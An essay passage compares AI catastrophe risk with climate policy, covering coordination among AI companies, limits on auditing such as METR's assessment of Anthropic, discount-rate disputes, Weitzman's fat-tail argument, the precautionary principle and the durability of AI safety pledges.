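*Notes from the other existential risk* contrasts billions of emitters with a handful of leading AI companies and about a dozen states that matter. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), however, says that AI involves more diverse actors than climate policy and sharper competition between them. The first description fits today's most advanced systems, but the second becomes more accurate as cheaper systems spread, and a rule that binds six companies will then cover less of the danger.

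Even a small number of actors may fail to agree. If countries responsible for half the world's emissions stop emitting, they prevent roughly half of further warming, but if half of the leading AI companies stop, the rest may build the same dangerous system a few months later. Each company's restraint does little good until nearly all the companies agree to stop, which gives the last one to agree a great deal of power over the others.

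In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, did not. *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (The Irish Times, 2026) says a pact between the United States and China would make everyone feel safer, but expects the attempt at regulation to fail. Climate history gives some reason to doubt such predictions of failure. China helped to wreck the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009, and now makes more than 80 percent of the world's solar panels. However, China built up its solar industry largely out of self-interest, while an AI pact would require both countries to give up an advantage.

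The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protected the ozone layer, is a more encouraging precedent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* attributes its success to scientific agreement about the danger, available substitutes for the harmful chemicals, and money for poorer countries. AI policy could copy the payments, but scientists have not reached a consensus on extinction risk, and there is no safe substitute for the most capable systems.

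Checking compliance may be harder than reaching agreement. Anyone with the right instrument can measure carbon dioxide in the air, but METR needed Anthropic's permission to see the company's data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. METR said this left the public relying on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal.

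One of Anthropic's reasons for not publishing what caused its AI development to accelerate has no parallel in climate policy. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that publishing the cause could give competitors a roadmap. He also called the information commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't tell how much of the secrecy serves safety.

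Inspectors could instead watch computer chips and data centres, which are large and easier to count. But METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic, so inspectors who tracked only computing power would have missed the acceleration.

### Discounting over five years and over centuries

The dispute between Nordhaus and Stern over discount rates matters much less if the danger is close. A loss five years from now keeps 93 percent of its value at Stern's rate of 1.4 percent and 76 percent at Nordhaus's rate of 5.5 percent. For a loss a century away, their valuations differ sixtyfold. Jones could therefore justify substantial safety spending over a ten-year horizon without giving any weight to future generations, if the risk is high enough.

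The dispute matters again if AI might end human history, because the loss would then include everything later generations would have had. The table shows the loss, in years of today's output, from a catastrophe in five years that ends all output, using each economist's own figures for growth, *δ* and *η*.

| Loss | Stern's numbers | Nordhaus's numbers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first 40 years of lost output | 39 years | 18 years | 2 |
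| All lost output | 995 years | 24 years | 41 |

Forty years roughly covers the remaining lives of people alive today, so someone who cares only about them can largely ignore the choice of discount rate. But for those who count all future people, the disagreement over the rate is nearly as large as in climate economics, even though the catastrophe is only five years away.

### Weitzman without a physical model

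The Resources essay bases its case on Weitzman's argument, part of which also applies to AI. Weitzman wrote about catastrophes where we know too little to put narrow enough bounds on the damage, and his main example was climate change. AI fits that description at least as well.

His fat tail, though, belonged to a distribution for a physical quantity that scientists could keep studying. Estimates of AI catastrophe have no such basis. Mekelberg's *AI should be about humans harnessing machines* reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at 10 percent. It is hard to say what measurement would change that estimate to 5 percent. Bhattacharya and Bera's *Our house is on fire* calls such figures mathematically unscientific but still holds that people should take them seriously.

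A 10 percent risk is too large to be a tail risk. If Weitzman's *λ* is 100, society would give up 91 percent of its consumption to remove a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, 9 percent to remove a 0.1 percent chance, and 1 percent to remove a 0.01 percent chance. How much to give up therefore depends on whose probability a government believes, and the shape of the distribution hardly matters.

Averaging the experts' estimates doesn't settle this. If one expert says 10 percent and an equally credible one says 0.01 percent, the average is about 5 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the first expert. The columnist in The American Conservative would give alarming estimates less weight because earlier alarms proved false. But nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of extinction, so people can only ever look back on false ones. Those false alarms are therefore better evidence against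 confident dates than against the danger itself.

Leah Stokes, who studies environmental policy in California, objects to the whole ranking. Harlan quotes her as saying that climate change already kills people, while the threat from AI is hypothetical. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, told Harlan that AI is more likely than climate change to end humanity. They can both be right, because Stokes is talking about observable harm and Ord about the worst case.

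Acting can also lead to catastrophe. In *The End of Doom and Cost-Benefit Methodology*, the economist Bryan Caplan endorses a challenge from the writer Ronald Bailey, who asked why nobody applies Weitzman's theorem to the chance that bad government policy wrecks civilisation. That chance seems remote for emission cuts, but AI raises a specific worry that if a careful developer slows down, a careless one will take the lead.

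Suppose a careful leader faces a 5 percent risk of catastrophe and could lower it to 3 percent by pausing, while a rival in the lead would bring a risk of 15 percent. If the pause gives the rival a one-in-four chance of taking the lead, the total risk rises to 6 percent. The pause reduces the total risk only if that chance is below one in six. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Companies also benefit from exaggerating the threat from a rival, because it gives them a reason to resist regulation at home.

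Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a duty under international law to regulate AI. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures when delay may have irreversible consequences. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, has long criticised strong versions of this principle. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he argued that they give no guidance, because regulating and failing to regulate both carry risks. But he accepts a narrower version for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, if the precaution is not too costly or dangerous. Outside audits of AI companies would probably pass that test. A halt by one country alone might fail it if that country really has a careless rival.

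### How long AI promises have lasted

American AI policy has already gone through the same kind of reversal as the social cost of carbon. In October 2023 Joe Biden issued an executive order to establish industry standards for AI development. Druzin and colleagues thought it fell far short because it concentrated on issues such as fraud, disinformation and cybersecurity. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

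Company promises have not proved much more reliable. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company dropped the pledge in February. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Even without an election, keeping the promise became more expensive as the time to keep it approached, which is the same pressure that makes promises of late emission cuts hard to believe.

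On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that provides for internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that finds the audits inconvenient can leave. It may still matter if investors or customers come to expect the audits.

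Climate policies lasted longest when ending them would have cost someone money, as with European emission permits and German solar contracts. Few people yet own anything that would lose value if an AI safety rule ended. Auditors and insurers might eventually have such a stake, but it would also make a mistaken rule harder to correct. That matters because views about AI can change quickly. METR's view of one company's bottlenecks changed several times in 11 weeks.
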